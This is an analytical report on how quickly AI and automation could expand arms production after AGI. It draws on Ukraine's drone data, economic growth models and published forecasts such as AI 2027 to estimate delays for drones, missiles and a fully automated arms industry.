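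New software also has to work with old machines and busy crews. The Army spent about a decade trying to pair Apache helicopters with a drone called the Shadow. The drone took too long to launch and couldn't fly in weather that the helicopters could handle, and its controls distracted pilots who already had too much to do. Better software might have solved the last problem, but the other two required a different drone. Lack of trust can also delay new software. In 2024, a Navy captain whose ship was involved in fighting the Houthis in Yemen put off installing an AI update because of uncertainty about using it in combat.

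Software-only tools avoid some of these problems because they are cheaper to test and cost almost nothing to copy. But they need computers, and the Pentagon can't train models on classified data in ordinary commercial data centers. It has asked Congress for $4.2 billion for secure AI infrastructure, which will take years to build even if Congress approves the money.

Steckler expects political and bureaucratic obstacles to fall quickly in a total war. That seems plausible for a tool like Maven, which is already in use. Learning to fight with a new kind of machine would take longer, and factory robots wouldn't speed that up.

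### Ukraine's drones

Ukraine has made millions of drones in factories and workshops without waiting for better robots. Counts vary, partly because there are so many small producers.

| Year | Drones made | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1,200 | Official and company data; leaves out orders from charities, military units and cities |
| 2023 | About 600,000 | Ukrainian press reports |
| 2024 | 1.7–2.2 million | The lower figure has the same gaps as the 2022 count |
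| 2025 | Over 4.5 million | Forecast made in October 2025 |
| 2026 | 7–10 million | Defense ministry's plan; president's statement in July |

The 2022 figure and the lower 2024 figure come from the research group StateWatch, as reported by Interfax-Ukraine (2025). The higher 2024 figure and the 2025 forecast come from *Game of drones* (2025), a study by the Polish research institute OSW. Online.UA's *Ukraine plans to produce over 7 million drones in 2026* (2026) gives the ministry's plan for 2026. The highest figure comes from President Zelensky, quoted in Struck-Feshchenko's *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year* (2026).

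Zelensky's ten million may be closer to capacity than to actual output. He was seeking foreign support to double the number, and Janes (2025) reports that in June 2025 he said Ukraine could already make about eight million unmanned systems a year but lacked the money. Deliveries have grown fast, though. *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (Powers, 2026) reports that the ministry's purchasing agency received almost 3.7 times as many drones as in the same period of 2025. That figure measures purchases rather than production, and some of them may have replaced drones that charities or military units used to buy.

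Much of the early growth in Ukraine's drone production came from volunteers who raised money and assembled drones in home workshops. New companies followed, and OSW counts 41 new aircraft manufacturers in 2022, 132 in 2023 and 183 in 2024. Drones account for almost all of that growth. Small, scattered workshops are harder for Russia to bomb, and they can tailor a drone to the unit that will use it. But quality varies widely, and Ukraine's drone forces have to operate more than 250 models.

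How much labor does a drone take? Reliable figures are hard to find, but wages and prices allow a rough estimate. A Ukrainian manufacturer told Steckler that its average worker earns $500 a month, or about $3 an hour. Most of Ukraine's expendable drones cost less than $1,000. If a tenth of that goes on wages, which is a guess, a $1,000 drone takes

$100 / $3 ≈ 34 hours

and a cheaper one takes less. Ten million drones at 34 hours each would keep about 170,000 people busy full-time. That is a lot of people, but only a little over 1% of the number who work in American factories.

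American workers earn about ten times as much, so the same labor would cost $1,000 per drone. For ten million drones, that comes to $10 billion, or only about 1% of the US defense budget of about $1 trillion. Robots could reduce this cost, but a government that badly wanted the drones could build them without waiting for robots.

A military that wants more drones might have to wait for parts. Ukraine's defense minister said that 96.2% of the drones its forces used in 2024 were Ukrainian-made, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Ukrainian drones made up over 96% of UAVs military used in 2024* (2024). But many of their components come from China, including electric motors, lithium-ion batteries, carbon fiber, cameras, antennas and circuits. China also supplies about 90% of the optical fiber available for drones controlled by cable instead of radio. The Centre for Eastern Studies (OSW) thinks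 China is unlikely to cut off supplies completely, since Ukraine can buy through other countries. The United States could hardly count on getting Chinese parts that way in a war with China.

Replacing those parts is expensive. American rules restrict Chinese components in weapons, and one manufacturer told Steckler that building drones in the United States is "literally 100 times more expensive" as a result. That is one company's claim and can't be true of every part, but it suggests that the hundreds of millions of drones a year that Denain and Rivière forecast would be much harder to build outside China. Robots could help make motors and batteries, but the factories would also need materials and machinery.

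Still, a small American company has shown that the Ukrainian approach can work elsewhere. SpektreWorks, which may have as few as 15 employees, won a $30 million contract in summer 2025 for a one-way attack drone called LUCAS, a copy of Iran's Shahed. The drone was flying in combat within a year. It is not yet clear how many the company can make.

### AI-directed human labor

The same approach could extend beyond drones if AI made inexperienced workers nearly as good as experts. In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion*, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar estimate that AI direction could raise total physical output about tenfold before robots took over the work. They multiply three gains:

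2 × 3 × 2 = 12

and round the result down to ten.

- Individual workers become twice as productive, because AI brings the average worker closer to the level of the best.
- Better-run firms give another factor of three, as AI spreads the methods of the most productive companies to the rest.
- Twice as many people do physical work, because AI has taken over the office jobs.

Both productivity gains can happen only once. Once everyone works about as well as the best people do today, better instructions can't add much more.

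Both estimated gains may be too high. Where the estimate relies on differences in pay, it treats them as differences in skill. But one welder may earn twice as much as another because of seniority, a union contract or a more dangerous site. The most productive firms may also have better machines and more experienced staff, which AI can't give to every firm at once. If good workers are part of why good firms do well, multiplying the two factors partly counts the same gain twice.

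Output also depends on machines and materials. Steel mills and chemical plants usually run day and night already. A workshop that runs 100 hours a week can raise output only 1.7-fold by adding shifts to fill all 168. To raise output tenfold, it would also have to make six times as much per hour with the same equipment and find ten times as much material.

The estimate may be too low in other respects. Poorer countries, where the average factory is further behind the best, could gain more than the United States. The tenfold figure is also for the whole economy. A government that wanted weapons could move people and steel out of civilian industries, so the arms industry's workforce could grow far more than twofold. AI direction would probably help most with wiring, assembly and repairs, where inexperience often holds people back more than a lack of machines.

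The Second World War is the closest precedent. American factories and shipyards hired huge numbers of people with no industrial experience and divided skilled trades into short jobs they could learn quickly. At the wartime growth rates Denain and Rivière found, tank output would grow tenfold in about a year and a half and fighter output in a little over two years. So growth on the scale Davidson and Hadshar expect has happened in particular industries without AI or modern robots.

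But those workers also had new plants and machine tools, and carmakers had stopped making cars. Steckler points out that the United States had two years to prepare before it entered the war. It also rushed the B-29 bomber into production before testing was complete, and engine trouble destroyed more B-29s than the enemy did. AI supervisors could catch some mistakes on an assembly line, but they could not make up for incomplete testing.

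I think AI-directed labor is a good reason to expect a shorter delay for mass production, but tenfold looks optimistic for heavy munitions unless a country also builds new plants. For small drones, which need little specialized machinery, tenfold could be too low if the parts are available.

### What software and drones can't replace

OSW cites estimates that drones destroy nearly 85% of the targets hit at the front in Ukraine and cause 70–80% of Russian casualties. Drones have also taken over some of the work of more expensive weapons. A Ukrainian charity says its interceptor drones cost less than $2,000 each and shoot down Russia's Geran attack drones.

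Even so, OSW expects drones to complement conventional weapons rather than replace them. Ukraine still uses millions of artillery shells and thousands of air-defense missiles a year. A $2,000 interceptor may stop a slow Geran, but it can't catch a ballistic missile. Conditions in Ukraine also suit drones unusually well, because Russian troops have to advance in small groups through minefields and fortifications. In a war across the Pacific, a ship or aircraft would have to carry a drone with a range of 15 kilometers most of the way to its target.

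Better software can make the shortage of munitions worse. If the United States kept striking 340 targets a day for a year, it would need about 125,000 weapons at one per target. Harper reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, asked in September whether its supply chains could support that kind of war for months or years. Maven can help commanders use their missiles more selectively, but it can't replace them when they run out.

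Opponents adapt as well. Ukraine tried fiber-optic drones in 2023 but dropped them in favor of AI guidance. Russia introduced its own in summer 2024, and they helped it push Ukrainian forces out of Russia's Kursk region the following year. These drones are heavier and less agile, but jamming can't affect them because the pilot controls them through a cable. Many engineers were trying to achieve the same protection with AI. Ukraine received its first new batch of fiber-optic drones in April 2025.

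Armies can fool AI even more cheaply with smoke, plywood tanks and inflatable launchers. US Marines once got past an AI camera by hiding in cardboard boxes. So a large advantage from a new model may last only until the enemy works out how to deceive it. Both sides can make such changes in workshops or on computers, so this contest can speed up long before factories have better robots.

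## How fast a fully automated arms industry could grow

A drone workshop or a shell plant relies on outside suppliers for its machines and parts, and on people for its labor. A fully automated arms industry could supply all of these itself. Robots would build and staff factories, and some of those factories would make the robots and machine tools for the next ones. Because of this loop, some forecasters think such an industry could outgrow any wartime industry in history.

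No single robot has to be able to copy itself. Forethought expects an array of machines in many factories, each making parts for other machines, that could reproduce the whole set between them. If every unit of machinery adds g units a year, the stock after t years is

N(t) = N₀e^(gt)

and the doubling time is

d = ln 2 / g ≈ 0.69 / g

At a rate of 0.69 a year, for example, the stock doubles every year. The most recent doubling of the number of robots in the world took six years.

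Weapons don't add to an automated arms industry's production capacity, because they can't be used to make more weapons or factories. Steel that goes into shells is no longer available for machine tools, so the industry has to choose between making weapons now and having more factories later.

### Two quick estimates

In Forethought's note, Davidson and Hadshar time the loop in two ways. The first asks how long factories take to produce as much as they are worth. In 2022, American manufacturers owned $5.4 trillion of physical capital and added $2.6 trillion of value, meaning the worth of their output minus the materials and services they bought. That gives

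5.4 / 2.6 ≈ 2 years

(The note prints the fraction upside down and the amounts in billions, but its answer of two years is right.)

Davidson and Hadshar adjust this figure. Building complex factories often takes more than a year, and labor makes up roughly half the cost of new capital, though robots should be cheaper than people. But automated factories could run day and night, and better management by AI might shorten the doubling time by a factor of two to four. They estimate a final doubling time of about a year or less.

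The starting figure of two years ignores wear, and it covers only manufacturing, while the power plants that supply the factories need far more capital for each dollar of output. But it also leaves out compounding, which would shorten it to about 1.4 years if new machinery went straight to work making more machinery.

The second method asks how quickly a humanoid robot could pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. Davidson and Hadshar assume that a robot works three times as many hours and is twice as productive per hour, so it earns $240,000. If it costs $100,000, the payback time is

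$100,000 / $240,000 a year ≈ 5 months

They consider a doubling time of five months too short, mainly because a robot's price today covers only a small part of the cost of the factory. If a company normally spreads that cost over ten years but the number of robots has to double in one, the factory adds ten times as much to the price of each robot. Doubling in five months would also mean finishing new factories within weeks. These corrections raise the estimate to one or two years. Cheap AI could then do the office and engineering work, which may be half the cost of a robot, bringing the estimate back to about a year.

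The agreement between the two methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because the adjustments are large and rough. At the end of the same note, Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the first real doublings would take "a few years". They mention solar panels, smartphones and electric cars as precedents, all of which have doubled about every two years.

The second method also shows why the loop can't start with today's robots. A robot that works at a quarter of human speed for 20 hours a day does a little less than one person's work, or about $35,000 worth a year. A $100,000 robot would take almost three years to pay for itself. If it wore out after three years, nearly all of its earnings would go toward replacing it, and the number of robots would hardly grow.

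### Counting what every industry buys

Binder's estimate covers the whole supply chain by using input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. The entry for aluminum smelting, for instance, includes electricity, ore and machining. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s, and American military planners later used it to study how fast industry could mobilize. According to Binder, Leontief's 1945 projection of how much steel the United States would need in 1950 was accurate to within a couple of percentage points.

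Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 1* (2026) aims to find the fastest rate at which every industry can grow together if the economy reinvests all its output. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to calculate this rate. The paper combines the US tables for 2017, which cover about 400 industries, with data on the equipment each industry owns and how fast it wears out.

As a simplified example, suppose an economy makes only one product, machinery, and $100 of machinery makes $120 of machinery a year. Production uses up $50 of materials, and replacing worn-out machines takes another $10. The remaining $60 is new machinery, so the economy grows at a rate of 0.6 a year and doubles in about 14 months. In the real calculation, the industries also have to be in the right proportions, because steel mills need electricity to expand and power companies need steel.

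Binder assumes full automation but no other new technology, and that humanoid robots costing $30,000 each do the physical work. The results depend on how hard factories use their equipment.

| Use of equipment | Growth rate a year | Doubling time | Doubling time if robots and computing cost ten times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| As today | 0.56 | 1.2 years | 2.1 years |
| Full capacity within today's shifts | 0.72 | 1 year | 1.7 years |
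| Emergency: day and night, with stops for maintenance | 0.79 | 11 months | 1.5 years |
| Every hour of the week, without stops | 1.26 | 7 months | 1 year |

Even if robots and computing cost ten times more than assumed, the automated economy would take less than twice as long to double in size. Robot manufacturing makes up only 1.4% of its output, while machinery rises from 1.1% of American output today to 17%, and construction from 5% to almost 20%. Once robots can do the work, growth depends far more on how quickly industry can build ordinary machines and buildings than on how quickly it can build robots.

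Binder then assumes that mining and fuel extraction need twice as much capital, which lowers the emergency growth rate from 0.79 to 0.70 per year. Adding delays of one month for equipment and six months for buildings lowers it to 0.59, a doubling time of 1.2 years. If people also consume part of the output, one standard economic model gives 0.32, a doubling time of 2.2 years.

Spending on weapons would slow growth just as consumption does. Binder calculates that an economy reinvesting half its output would double every 20 months instead of every year. If a country with such an economy spent the other half on weapons for four years, it would end up with weapons worth about five times its first year's output. If it instead reinvested everything for three years and made only weapons in the fourth, it would end up with eight times that output in weapons. But it would be almost unarmed for the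 first three years, and a factory that makes excavators can't quickly switch to missiles. A country that expects a war soon would therefore have to give up much of the growth.

### Getting there from today's economy

The maximum growth rate applies to an economy that already consists mostly of heavy industry. Today's economy makes too many consumer goods and services and too few machines to grow that fast. In *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 2: Transition Dynamics* (2026), Binder first considers a simple case in which investors put a fixed share of national output into a new, fully automated sector, which reinvests everything it makes.

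Let Y be the existing economy's yearly output, s the share invested and K the new sector's capital. Then K grows by gK + sY a year, and starting from zero it reaches

K(t) = (sY/g)(e^(gt) − 1)

If k is the capital needed per dollar of yearly output, the new sector matches the old economy when K = kY. Total output has then doubled, after

T = (1/g) ln(1 + gk/s)

In the United States k is about 3, and about 13% of output goes into physical capital. With g = 0.6,

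T = (1/0.6) ln(1 + 0.6 × 3 / 0.13) ≈ 4.5 years

Cutting the investment to a thousandth of output lengthens this to only 12.5 years, because the new sector soon grows mainly from its own production.

The value of k is probably too high. An economy that needs $3 of capital per dollar of output can grow by at most a third a year, even if it reinvests all its output, so a sector growing at 0.6 must need less. The highest k consistent with that rate is 1/0.6, or about 1.7, which would shorten T to 3.6 years.

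An arms industry also doesn't have to match the whole economy. The US defense budget is roughly 3% of national output. If the government put 1% of output a year into an automated sector, the same formula with k = 3 gives

(1/0.6) ln(1 + 0.6 × 3 × 0.03 / 0.01) ≈ 3.1 years

for that sector to reach the size of the defense budget. This is optimistic in one respect, since such a small sector could hardly contain its own chip plants, mines and machine-tool makers. It would have to keep buying from the human economy.

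Binder's fuller model divides the economy into 71 sectors and calculates the fastest growth path that keeps people's consumption at today's level. It measures the economy's size by the output of utilities, chiefly electricity, because everything else needs it. This output doubles in 4.3 years if equipment is used as much as it is today, and in 2.4 years if it is used at emergency levels. Realistic construction delays and reinvestment raise the 2.4 years to between four and five.

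The second doubling is faster than the first because by then the economy has the right mix of industries. If the economy reinvests half its output and new capital takes six months to come into use, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second takes 2.3. Reinvesting more than about 70% doesn't help, since the industries that make machines can't expand any faster.

In this model, output of machinery and metals doubles within months because America now makes far less of them than fast growth requires. This matters for weapons, which need machine tools and metal more than a doubled power grid. At emergency use, the number of robots passes 20 million around the fourth year and reaches hundreds of millions by the eighth, if suppliers of gears and other scarce parts can keep up.

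The model begins with robots that can already do all the work, so the four or five years start at full automation, not at AGI. Binder also assumes that a planner chooses the best investments for the entire economy, but real planners can choose badly, as when they bought three unproven production lines for Mesquite. The estimate could also be too long, because the model starts from today's economy, and industry may already have built many of the necessary machines by the time full automation is possible.

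### Chips

Every robot needs computing power, and advanced chips are among the hardest products to make more of. A factory for these chips takes two to four years to build, and only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the smallest chip features.

Replying to readers as djbinder, Binder argues that chips are a small share of the capital an automated economy needs, and that such an economy can make up for long lead times by building extra capacity in advance. If the economy grows at 0.6 a year, a chip factory that takes three years to build has to be about six times as large as demand requires when construction starts, since e^(0.6 × 3) ≈ 6. Building this much extra capacity is expensive, but the table above suggests that even if robots and computing cost ten times as much, the doubling time would be about a year and a half at emergency use.

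This reply is more convincing for the long run than for the first few years, when nobody will have built the extra capacity. Binder acknowledges not having studied chips in detail and says a shortage could be hidden inside one of the model's larger sectors.

Growth depends heavily on how much computing each robot needs. Part 1 uses Joseph Carlsmith's estimate that a million billion operations a second may be enough to match a human brain, with a plausible range spanning a factor of 10,000. At the central estimate, one server with eight AI chips could run 30 robots, so 20 million robots would need about five million chips. If each robot needed 100 times as much computing, they would need more than 500 million chips, which chipmakers could not supply for many years.

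GPT-6 Astra took hours over some simple tasks, and its most successful versions were expensive to run, which suggests that early robot controllers could need much more computing than the central estimate. But repetitive factory work could use small models or finished programs that need very little computing. A chip shortage would therefore probably hold back construction and repair robots more than assembly lines. Drones and missiles need chips too, though many can use older types that don't require ASML's most advanced machines.

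### Tasks that stay manual

Economists have a more general reason to expect slow growth. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti of Stanford model production as a chain of tasks with weak links. Output depends mostly on the scarcest task, so producing one missile part a thousand times faster adds little output if a person still has to make another part.

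They use a many-task version of the formula that earlier combined experiments with thinking:

Y = (Σ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Here Yᵢ is the output of task i, and σ measures how easily one task can make up for another. Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3, which is low enough that total output stays finite even if machines do all but one task infinitely well.

In one modeled scenario, AI continues the historical pattern of automation, and economic growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. In a second scenario, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth then approaches 10% by 2040 and becomes explosive around 2060. If people always have to do 3% of the tasks, growth doesn't explode in either scenario and eventually falls to about 0.5% a year, the rate at which people improve.

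Binder replies that output could grow even if some tasks can never be automated. If people still had to do one in 20 of their present tasks, the workers released from the other 19 could move to that one. Provided they could learn the job, output could grow 20-fold before labor ran short. Binder expects that somebody would have found a way to automate the rest by then.

Jones and Tonetti's own equations leave almost as much room. If the share of tasks that people do falls from m₀ to m and machines do the others without limit, output can rise by a factor of

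(m₀/m)^(1/(1−σ)) × L^(−σ/(1−σ))

where L is labor's share of income today. By their estimates people do 19% of tasks and receive 58% of income. If 3% of tasks stay manual forever, the factor is about 18, or slightly more than four doublings. That would be a severe limit over a century but not in an arms race, where a country with 18 times its present industrial output would be far ahead of any rival that had not automated.

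The main disagreement is about how quickly the other tasks will be automated. Jones and Tonetti extend past rates of automation into the future, whereas Binder assumes that AGI and suitable robots can already do the work. Past rates may be a poor guide to a technology meant to replace human thinking. They are also uncertain, because Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to estimate which tasks machines were doing in each year, a measurement they call "heroic". But Binder's calculation is not evidence that robots will soon be able to do every repair and wire every missile. If the last necessary tasks take 20 years to automate, a self-sustaining arms industry cannot start for 20 years, however fast it could grow afterward.

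### Slow adoption, scarce resources and political limits

Companies could take years to install robots that already work. Binder argues that this would delay rapid growth but not prevent it, and that AGI would spread more like an influx of skilled workers than a new kind of machine. That comparison is more convincing for office work than for factories, which have to rebuild their production lines. A delay of a few years is small next to the uncertainty about when AGI will arrive, but it matters a great deal between rival countries. If output doubles every year, a country that installs its robots two years late has a quarter of the output it could have had.

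Raw materials look like a smaller obstacle. Mining is only about 1% of output, so even much poorer ores would barely slow growth. Oil is the exception, because according to Part 1, the world has already extracted about half of the oil it can recover, and building enough capital for an economy four times as large would use up most of the rest. Replacing fossil fuels with solar panels and four hours of battery storage would lower the emergency rate from 0.79 to 0.45, and nuclear power would lower it to 0.50. The economy would still double in about a year and a half. However, four hours of storage wouldn't power a factory through the night, so growth on a reliable solar grid would probably be slower.

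These figures are for a country that makes everything it needs. If it relied on imports, a blockade could stop its industry long before global supplies ran out, for example by cutting off the rare-earth magnets for its motors.

Governments could also decide not to allow an industrial explosion. Binder thinks such restraint would be unstable, because any state or country that permitted the robots would soon be much richer than its neighbors. Fear of a rival's weapons would make restraint even harder. But even temporary obstacles could affect a military forecast. Safety rules, local opposition to power plants or a dispute over land could each delay growth by a year or two, and a democracy may find such obstacles harder to override in peacetime.

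An online commenter on Fin Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, makes the broader criticism that the analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. This seems right. Leontief's steel projection was impressive, but it covered an economy that kept broadly the same methods for five years. Nobody has tested input-output tables on an economy that replaces its whole workforce and doubles every year. In Part 1, Binder accepts that full automation may not happen, and argues only that economists who predict slow growth are really making a claim about technology.

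The calculation still helps with military forecasting because it rules out some reasons to expect a long delay. If robots could do all the work, a shortage of steel or ordinary machinery would probably delay a large arms industry by several years rather than several decades.

Growth may speed up after the first doublings. As factories gain experience, robots should become cheaper to make, so each one can pay for its successor sooner. Forethought expects the growth rate itself to double after the number of robots has doubled one to five times. If that took three doublings of a year each, the next three would take a year and a half in total. Davidson and Hadshar think doubling times could eventually fall to weeks or days, because rats can double their numbers in about six weeks and fruit flies in days. These examples are evidence that physics permits such fast doubling, but they are weak evidence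 about how quickly steel mills could double.

### What a head start would be worth

Suppose two countries have equal industries, and one starts to double its output every year while the other stands still. After two years the first has four times the output. If the second then begins to grow at the same rate, the ratio stays at four, even though the absolute gap keeps widening. In general, if R₀ is the leader's starting output divided by its rival's, L the lead in years and d the doubling time, the ratio becomes

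R = R₀ × 2^(L/d)

By Binder's figures, an economy that consumes part of its output doubles every 2.2 years. At that rate, a two-year lead would make the leader only 1.9 times as large as its rival.

The relative size of two countries' industrial bases at the start can matter as much as a lead in AI. Chinese factories installed about nine times as many industrial robots as American ones in 2025. Robot installations are a crude measure of industrial strength, but if China's whole industrial base were nine times as large, the United States would need a lead of more than three doublings to draw level, or over three years at one doubling a year. So even if an American company built AGI first, China could be the first to mass-produce weapons with it, especially if Chinese companies developed or copied a similar system within a year or two.

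A country can also catch up by reinvesting more. If an economy that reinvests everything grows at a rate of 0.8 per year, a leader that reinvests half grows at 0.4. A rival that starts two years later from the same initial size but reinvests everything will catch up two years after it starts. Until then, it would have to hold down both consumption and weapons production.

In the Forethought podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and his colleague Will MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian governments might have an advantage here, and whether one could lose the race to AGI but still achieve industrial dominance. An authoritarian government could find it easier to limit consumption and clear land for factories, but it could also invest badly, with fewer people able to object. They also discuss whether a country with twice its rival's output could gain the equivalent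 of a 30-year technological lead, enough for military dominance. A rich economy now takes roughly 30 years to double, but a country that has built many more factories hasn't necessarily made 30 years' worth of discoveries.

Population would matter less than it does now. Binder points out that a small country with an automated industry could produce far more firepower than a populous one without it. The small country would still need land, energy and access to materials.

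Weapons would also lag behind the factories that make them. If output doubles every year and each new missile line needs a year of tests before the armed forces accept its products, only half the missile lines a country has built will be in service. A rival whose missiles have already been accepted, or one that makes simple drones, could cancel out a one-year industrial lead.

Four times the output wouldn't guarantee victory either. A country falling behind might still have enough nuclear weapons to deter an attack. It could also bomb the leader's power plants and chip factories before the lead had grown much. Without electricity, an automated industry would stop producing both weapons and the robots to repair the damage.

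## How much delay this adds to forecasts

A country with AGI doesn't have to finish testing a new weapon before it starts on the factory. It can test the weapon, buy robots and put up buildings at the same time, and only the slowest of these holds it up. The production ramp, the climb from the first accepted weapons to the intended rate, has to wait for all of them. If A is the time for design and testing, B the time for robots and factories, and C the ramp, the delay is

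D = max(A, B) + C

If testing takes three years and the factory takes two, finishing the factory a year sooner saves nothing.

When A and B are uncertain, putting their averages into the formula underestimates the total. Suppose each is equally likely to take one year or three, independently of the other. Each averages two years, but in three cases out of four at least one takes three, so the slower one averages two and a half. A forecaster who uses the averages gets a date six months too early.

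### Three cases

The totals in this table are this report's own calculations, in years after AGI arrives. Each cell gives a central value and a range. People do the manual work in the first two cases, and capable robots arrive at the same time as AGI in the third.

| | New drone, existing workshops | New missile, expanded plant | Arms industry without human labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design and testing (A) | 0.1 (0.1–0.25) | 1.5 (0.9–3.3) | 1.5 (0.9–3.3) |
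| Robots and factories (B) | 0 | 2 (0.7–4.5) | 3 (1–10) |
| Production ramp (C) | 1.2 (0.5–2.5) | 1.7 (1.2–2.3) | 4 (3.1–5) |
| **Total** | **1.3 (0.6–2.8)** | **3.7 (2.1–6.8)** | **7 (4.1–15)** |

The low end of each total applies only if everything goes well, and the high end only if everything goes badly, so the true figure is more likely to be near the middle.

For the first two cases, the ramp comes from growth rates. If output has to rise by a factor x and grows g-fold a year, it takes

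C = ln x / ln g

For **the drone**, the goal is to produce a new AI-designed model at twice today's output. The testing estimate of 0.1 years assumes five one-week rounds, and the upper figure of three months allows for a less cooperative army. Almost all of the range comes from the production ramp, which is probably limited more by parts than by labor. Deliveries to Ukraine's purchasing agency grew 3.7-fold in a year, according to Powers, a rate that would double them in about six months. World output of small attack drones grew only 1.32-fold a year in Denain and Rivière's data, and would take two and a half years to double at that rate. The central value for the ramp lies between the doubling times of ten and 19 months implied by Ukraine's own totals for 2025 and 2026. A country that only wanted to switch its workshops to the new model, without making more drones, could do so in a month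 or two.

The missile example assumes a new missile built at 3.3 times the plant's old rate, the same increase that Lockheed plans for its Patriot interceptor. The central estimate for testing is 18 months, taken from the earlier five-flight example with AI doing the analysis and a cleared test range but no robots. The low estimate adds robots, and the high one is the original 40 months. For the factory, Denain and Rivière's figures give about eight months to refit an existing plant and two years to build a new one in the West. The high estimate comes from the Mesquite plant, which will have taken about four and a half years from the Army's first contract to production if it starts in 2027 as planned. The estimates for increasing production use Denain and Rivière's growth rates for American fighters in the Second World War and for American and European shells since 2022.

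This total depends most on how long the factory takes. It is 3.2 years with the refit and 6.2 with another Mesquite, while the whole range of testing times changes it only from 3.7 to 5 years. Cutting the tests from 18 months to ten and a half saves no time, because the factory still takes two years.

The central total is close to the four years that Lockheed has allowed itself without AGI, but Lockheed's missile is already approved. The total may be slightly too long, because the growth rates come from periods when countries were also building factories. It could also be too short, because it assumes that someone orders the parts that take longest to make while the missile is still being tested. If the government waited for approval and the missile then took 25 months to make, the low end of the usual range, the first delivery would come after 3.6 years, and production would only be starting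 to increase.

**The industry without human labor.** The central estimate for robots is three years, which is Denain and Rivière's interval between a surge in demand and a plausible output of five to ten million humanoids a year. The low estimate of one year comes from *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues. The high estimate of ten years comes from Brooks's rule for new robot technology. For the ramp, the range is from 3.1 years, the earlier estimate for an automated sector the size of the US defense budget, to five years, from Binder's model with realistic construction delays.

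The total depends far more on robots than on any other input. Varying only the robot input moves the total from 5.5 to 14 years, while varying the ramp moves it by less than two years. The central figure partly double-counts the building of robots, which Binder's model already includes. But three years may be far too short to automate the rarest repairs, and an industry without people would need to automate all of them.

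### If robots come early or late

The next table repeats the calculation, using central values, for three possible arrival dates of capable general-purpose robots. "Before AGI" means early enough that factories already have all the robots they need when AGI arrives.

| Case | Robots before AGI | Robots with AGI | Robots five years after AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |
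| Missile | 2.7 years | 3.2 years | 3.7 years |
| Industry without human labor | 5.5 years | 7 years | 12 years |

For the missile, the table assumes that plentiful robots would cut construction from 24 months to 18 and let production grow as fast as wartime fighter production did. Robots that arrived with AGI would be too few to help with construction but would be in time to speed up the growth in production. Robots that arrived five years later would be too late to help with either. Nobody has measured these effects, so the differences between the columns are more useful than the figures.

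The first column also describes the imagined world used as a baseline for working out how much of a delay is due to robotics. When robots are five years late, subtracting the first column from the third gives a robotics delay of zero for the drone, one year for the missile and six and a half years for the industry. During that delay, a country could keep making weapons with human workers.

Once robots are in place, weapons testing is the industry's slowest track, at 18 months. An industry that made only approved weapons could skip most of this testing and reach the milestone in about four years.

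If Binder is right that AGI could control robots almost immediately, the five-year wait in the third column could come only from the robots' hardware.

### Why money spent on robots before AGI shortens the delay

Suppose an automated industry needs N robots, has N₀ on the day AGI arrives, and doubles the number every d months. The wait for the remaining robots is

t = d log₂(N / N₀)

Binder's model has about 20 million robots at work in its fourth year. By the end of 2026 the world will have made roughly 70,000 humanoids. Reaching 20 million from there would take a little over eight doublings, or almost five years at the 2026 pace of one doubling every seven months. A spending surge from the end of 2027 would produce about three million by the end of 2030, and reaching 20 million from that point would take fewer than three doublings, or about 19 months. The earlier spending would save more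 than three years.

Deploying robots early also exposes hidden faults, like the one in the legs of Agility's humanoids. It gives suppliers of gears and motors time to expand and lets engineers collect recordings of real work. A company that waited for AGI would have to do all of this afterward, and much of it has to be done in sequence.

Cotra's ten-year forecast for self-sufficient AI depends on companies automating physical work and software in parallel, which they are already trying to do. Forecasters on Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions, give an 80% chance that some organization or state will launch a $500 billion project to expand robot manufacturing before 2031.

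Early spending helps only while robots are the slowest track. In the central industry case, getting them 18 months sooner saves 18 months, but three years sooner saves no more than that because the weapons tests would still be running. The money also has to go to the right machines, since a fleet of humanoids that move well but have weak hands would add little to N₀.

### What forecasters have published

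*AI 2027* has the most detailed military timetable. In the ending where the United States and China keep racing, superintelligence arrives in December 2027. In 2028 both countries set up special economic zones where the usual rules are waived and AI plans everything. Existing factories switch to making robots, and workers follow instructions through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses. Most of the new capacity goes into building more capacity rather than weapons. By the end of the year the zones make a million robots a month, and by 2029 both countries have large arsenals of new weapons, including swarms of insect-sized drones.

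*AI 2027*'s milestone of a million robots a month is vague, because the scenario describes "a variety of robots" and the world already makes more than two and a half million robot vacuum cleaners and other wheeled robots a month. If most of the million were humanoids, output would be 12 million a year, a little more than the five to ten million that Denain and Rivière consider plausible after three years. *AI 2027* reaches its milestone in one year. The two forecasts don't strictly contradict each other, since Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary engineers and managers run the expansion. But *AI 2027* justifies such speed mainly by noting that a car factory makes its own weight in cars in less than a year, which is weak evidence for how soon someone could supply 24 times as many planetary reducers.

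Kokotajlo and colleagues have since revised their AI timelines. The Independent reports that at the end of 2025 Kokotajlo thought progress was "somewhat slower" than in the scenario and expected the key milestone around 2030. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, by Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, put real progress at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. Their timelines had become slightly shorter again, and the forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario from July 2026, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the US and Chinese governments had not stepped in.

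These revisions concern AI progress, not the speed of robot production. If superintelligence came at the end of 2030 and the rest of *AI 2027* stayed the same, factories would reach a million robots a month at the end of 2031. The delay would still be one year, and the newer evidence about coding doesn't make that figure more or less likely.

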